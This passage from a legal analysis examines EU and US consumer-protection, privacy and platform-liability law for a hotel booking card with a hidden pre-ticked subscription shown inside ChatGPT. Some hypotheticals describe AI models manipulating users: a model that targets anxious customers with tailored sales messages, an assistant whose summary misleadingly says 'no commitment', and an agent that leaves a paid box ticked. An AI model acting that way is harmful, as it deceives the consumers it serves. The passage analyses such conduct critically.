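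In a 2022 case about a hotel booking on Booking.com, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count for this purpose, however clear the rest of the page is. The label "Reserve" doesn't include the charge of €12 a month, so the user has a strong claim either way. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online traders to provide a simple way to withdraw from a contract on their site. The withdrawal period is usually 14 days, so it will usually have ended for someone who discovers the club after two months.

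### The AI Act's high threshold

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

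An ordinary ticked box isn't an AI system, and losing €12 a month is unlikely to count as significant harm for most people. The ban would be more relevant if Lisbon Rooms used a model to find anxious customers and write each of them a personal sales message. The Act separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation, which could cover the use of money worries that Jiang and colleagues observed, but the harm must be significant there too. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission counted financial harm and told regulators to consider cumulative effects. A scheme that took small sums from thousands of poor customers might therefore meet the threshold, though no such case seems to have been decided.

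### How EU law classifies ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. This was the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The deadline for compliance is January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026).

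The designation leaves the status of ordinary chat unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people can use it without searching the web. They argue that chat might still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its yearly assessment of the service's risks. If so, third-party cards arguably belong in the assessment too, since it must cover effects on consumer protection. OpenAI would then have to reduce the risks it found, but the user wouldn't get the €12 back this way.

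Article 25 of the DSA looks more relevant because it bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But it applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. Search engines are a separate category. OpenAI's plugin directory might count as a platform, as phone app stores do, but the Commission's decision doesn't appear to settle this question.

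Even on a platform, Article 25 doesn't cover practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers. Lisbon Rooms' box involves both kinds of practice, so Article 25 would add little. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are too weak to prevent harmful design.

Before the designation, Hogan Lovells described a dispute between Italy's communications and competition authorities over whether AI agents (assistants that act for users) count as intermediaries under the DSA. OpenAI would need to count as an intermediary to use the law's protections for them.

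### When a host could be liable in the EU

Under the DSA, a company that stores other people's content is generally not liable for it until it knows that the content is illegal. It has no general duty to monitor the content, but once it knows, it has to act quickly. If the user clearly reported the ticked box and OpenAI ignored the complaint, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on this protection.

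The protection has an exception for platforms where consumers buy from traders. Such a platform can be liable under consumer law if it presents an offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its control, is the provider. OpenAI's advice to match ChatGPT's look could expose it to liability under this exception. OpenAI could answer that the third party's name and logo appear above each card. A court would have to decide whether an average consumer notices them, and the user's lawyer could draw heavily on the browser research to argue that they don't.

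In a 2016 case about a similar confusion, the Court of Justice held that a Belgian garage could count as the seller of a used car it had sold without making clear to the customer that the car belonged to a private individual. The case concerned faulty goods, and the garage had handled the sale itself, so the ruling would apply more easily to a host that takes bookings in its own name than to one that only shows a card.

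Privacy law may give hosts less protection than the DSA does. In 2019, the Court held that a fashion shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and sending visitors' data through an embedded "Like" button, though not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, OpenAI could share responsibility for passing conversation details from ChatGPT to Lisbon Rooms, but probably not for Lisbon Rooms' later deal with advertisers. In December 2025, the Court ruled that the operator of an advertising marketplace could not rely on the protection for hosting services to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

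### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 10 of the Act borrows the DSA's wording on deceptive interfaces but would apply to every trader with an online interface. Lisbon Rooms would therefore be covered whether or not a chat counts as a platform. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

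The proposal also lists 62 practices that would always be unfair. Ten of them are dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentions free trials that become paid subscriptions, which is close to how Lisbon Rooms' club works. The Commission could add new patterns without a new law, which seems useful for assistants because their interfaces change every few months.

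Article 26 sets rules for software that can make contracts on a consumer's behalf. According to the law firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), when consumers first use such software, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as purchases above a certain price), or none.

If the agent's provider earned a payment for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose the payment and ask the consumer for confirmation, even if the consumer had given the agent full autonomy. A host could no longer hide a €10 hotel commission, for example. The firm reads this as a duty of loyalty, since the agent could act alone only if it had no conflict of interest.

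The incentive is sensible, but it could bring back many of the prompts that assistants have been removing. If most hotels pay commission, users will confirm commissions as automatically as they accept cookies. It is also unclear how Article 26 would apply when a user presses "Reserve" on a card, because the assistant may only have displayed the offer. Dolejš reports that an agent would still be covered by the rules even if the user approved every purchase, but that doesn't settle whether showing a third party's card makes ChatGPT the agent for that purchase.

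Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the proposal's new bans but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, object that the Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist, and they leave open whether the rules on AI agents protect consumers well enough.

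### American law on hidden subscriptions

Suppose a user in California sees the same card with prices in dollars. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A monthly charge in small grey type could easily qualify as deceptive.

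For subscriptions, the FTC can also enforce the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. Under ROSCA, a company that will keep charging customers unless they cancel must clearly disclose the terms before it takes their billing details, get their express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Lisbon Rooms fails at least the first two requirements. ROSCA also lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a first violation, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone.

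In October 2024 the FTC adopted a detailed "click to cancel" rule to make leaving a subscription easier. According to Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down just before it was due to take effect. The court's July 2025 decision concerned the FTC's procedure. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs.

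The FTC reopened its rulemaking on negative option marketing in March 2026 by requesting public comments. It offered no draft rule and asked whether a new rule was needed at all (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). There seems to be no replacement rule as of early December. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress he thought the agency protected consumers best by taking companies to court.

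### The Amazon Prime settlement

The largest of these court cases ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers.

The FTC had objected to designs very similar to those in the hotel card. Amazon repeatedly offered shoppers Prime during checkout, and the option to buy without it was harder to find. Some buttons completed the purchase without making clear that they also started a subscription. To cancel, customers had to get through four pages, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

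Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon then settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and it may no longer word the refusal as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The settlement binds only Amazon, and other courts don't have to follow it, but other companies now know roughly what the FTC will object to. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* mentions a similar case the FTC brought against Uber in 2025.

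### California's rule on consent

California's privacy law states that agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. Under the state's regulations, the effect of the design matters most, so a company can break the rule without meaning to.

The rule covers only privacy choices, and only at larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. Californian companies also need consent less often than European ones, because they can usually share adults' data until the person objects. But under the law, people must opt in before a company enrols them in a scheme that trades discounts for their data, such as Lisbon Rooms' club, and the company couldn't rely on the ticked box as consent. The user could challenge the €12 charge under California's separate law on automatic renewals, which requires affirmative consent to the terms.

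In 2025, California's privacy regulator fined the clothing company Todd Snyder after a faulty privacy tool stopped customers from opting out. The regulator didn't accept that the tool's supplier was to blame. Lisbon Rooms probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming an outside sales tool or a model for the ticked box.

### When a host could be liable in the US

The closest American precedents for assistants come from app stores. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund parents at least $32.5 million for purchases their children had made in apps. Amazon fought a similar case and lost in 2016. Other companies had made most of the apps, but Apple and Amazon ran the payment systems and charged people without proper consent. A company that takes payment for a hotel room through its assistant would be in much the same position. OpenAI is less exposed to this kind of liability as long as sellers handle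 their own checkouts.

Courts have also held intermediaries responsible without finding that they wrote anything false. Qchex, a website for creating and sending cheques, did too little to verify who owned the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it heavily. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the site itself had caused harm through an unfair practice. An assistant's provider could face a similar argument if it kept showing cards from a company it knew was cheating people.

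The host's main defence would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else supplied. The defence looks strong for the card, which comes from Lisbon Rooms, but it is weaker if the host helped to create the deception. It is weaker still for the model's own words, such as "members pay just €140, with no commitment" below the card. No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a model's summary of what a third party sent.

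A 2026 ruling gives an indirect clue about whose act it is when an assistant does something for a user. A federal appeals court set aside an order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. That helps companies that make agents, but a seller could use the same reasoning against a user, arguing that a box the agent left ticked was the user's own choice. The ruling interpreted a computer hacking law, so it doesn't decide whether that argument would succeed.

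British guidance on businesses' own AI agents is firmer. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority considers consumer law to apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent acts. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that the authority won't accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as an excuse. The guidance is not itself law. It would plainly cover a model that Lisbon Rooms used to write its sales messages, but how it applies to a host that displays them is less clear.

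The main questions in the hotel case stand as follows in December 2026.

| Question | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company rely on a hidden, pre-ticked box? | Settled: no, for consent to data sharing or to paid extras | Largely settled: a hidden subscription breaks ROSCA, and California rejects privacy consent from dark patterns |
| Is there a general ban on deceptive interfaces? | In force for online platforms, with exclusions; proposed for all traders | No separate ban, but Section 5 covers deceptive designs |
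| Must an assistant disclose its commission on a purchase? | Partly: paid search rankings need disclosure now, and Article 26 would go further | No specific rule for assistants, though hiding it may be deceptive |
| Is the host liable for a third party's card? | No known ruling | No known ruling |

### What OpenAI's terms do

OpenAI's terms for developers, last updated in December 2025, put nearly all the responsibility on the developer, Lisbon Rooms. It is "solely responsible" for its app and for any purchase on its own site. It must also cover OpenAI's losses if somebody sues over the app, while the terms limit OpenAI's liability under the agreement to $100.

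These terms settle which of the two companies pays. The user never agreed to them, so they can't take away any claim the user has against OpenAI. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay, OpenAI could demand that Lisbon Rooms reimburse it, though that right is worth little if Lisbon Rooms has disappeared or has no money.

The terms describe OpenAI and the developer as "separate and independent controllers" of personal data, or as processors where their own terms with users make them so. EU courts look at who decides why and how to use the data, so that description isn't decisive there. The terms, like the plugin guidelines, also forbid implying that OpenAI made or endorsed an app. This would help OpenAI argue that it tried to prevent confusion, although its design advice would weaken that argument.

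### Should the host share the blame?

One argument for holding the host liable is that it controls which apps users see. OpenAI decides which apps to list and how to label their cards, and it can remove an app at any time. It can also spread the cost of stronger checks over more than a billion users, who could not reasonably investigate every hotel company themselves. If a dishonest developer is small, foreign or no longer operating, users may have nobody else to sue. The argument is stronger if the host earns a commission, because it then profits when a pre-ticked box adds a charge to the user's bill.

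American courts have disagreed about similar arguments over physical goods. In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a laptop battery that exploded after an outside seller sold it on Amazon's site, largely because Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the customer. A year later, the Supreme Court of Texas refused to treat Amazon as the seller in another case because it had never owned the product.

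One argument against holding hosts strictly liable is that they can't detect every deception. OpenAI can't see how many rooms a hotel has left, and a server can change its card's wording minutes after a review. If OpenAI had to pay for every deception it missed, it might list only large companies that could afford insurance, which would favor Booking.com over a family-run guesthouse. The makers of a free, open-source assistant such as Goose might stop showing third-party interfaces altogether. Strict liability would also give hosts a reason to inspect far more of what passes between users and apps, including private conversations.

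These objections are persuasive against making hosts liable for everything, but much weaker where the host has the relevant facts. A host knows what its own confirmation dialog contains, how much it charges, what commission it earns and which complaints it has received. The host could reasonably be held responsible for those things, and Lisbon Rooms for the number of rooms it says are left.

Tying a host's liability to what it knows can reward it for not testing its apps, because a host that never tests receives fewer warnings that it could later be accused of ignoring. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a few basic checks, such as verifying who runs an app and retesting it after it changes, and by ensuring that a host that finds a problem and fixes it quickly is no worse off than if it had never tested.
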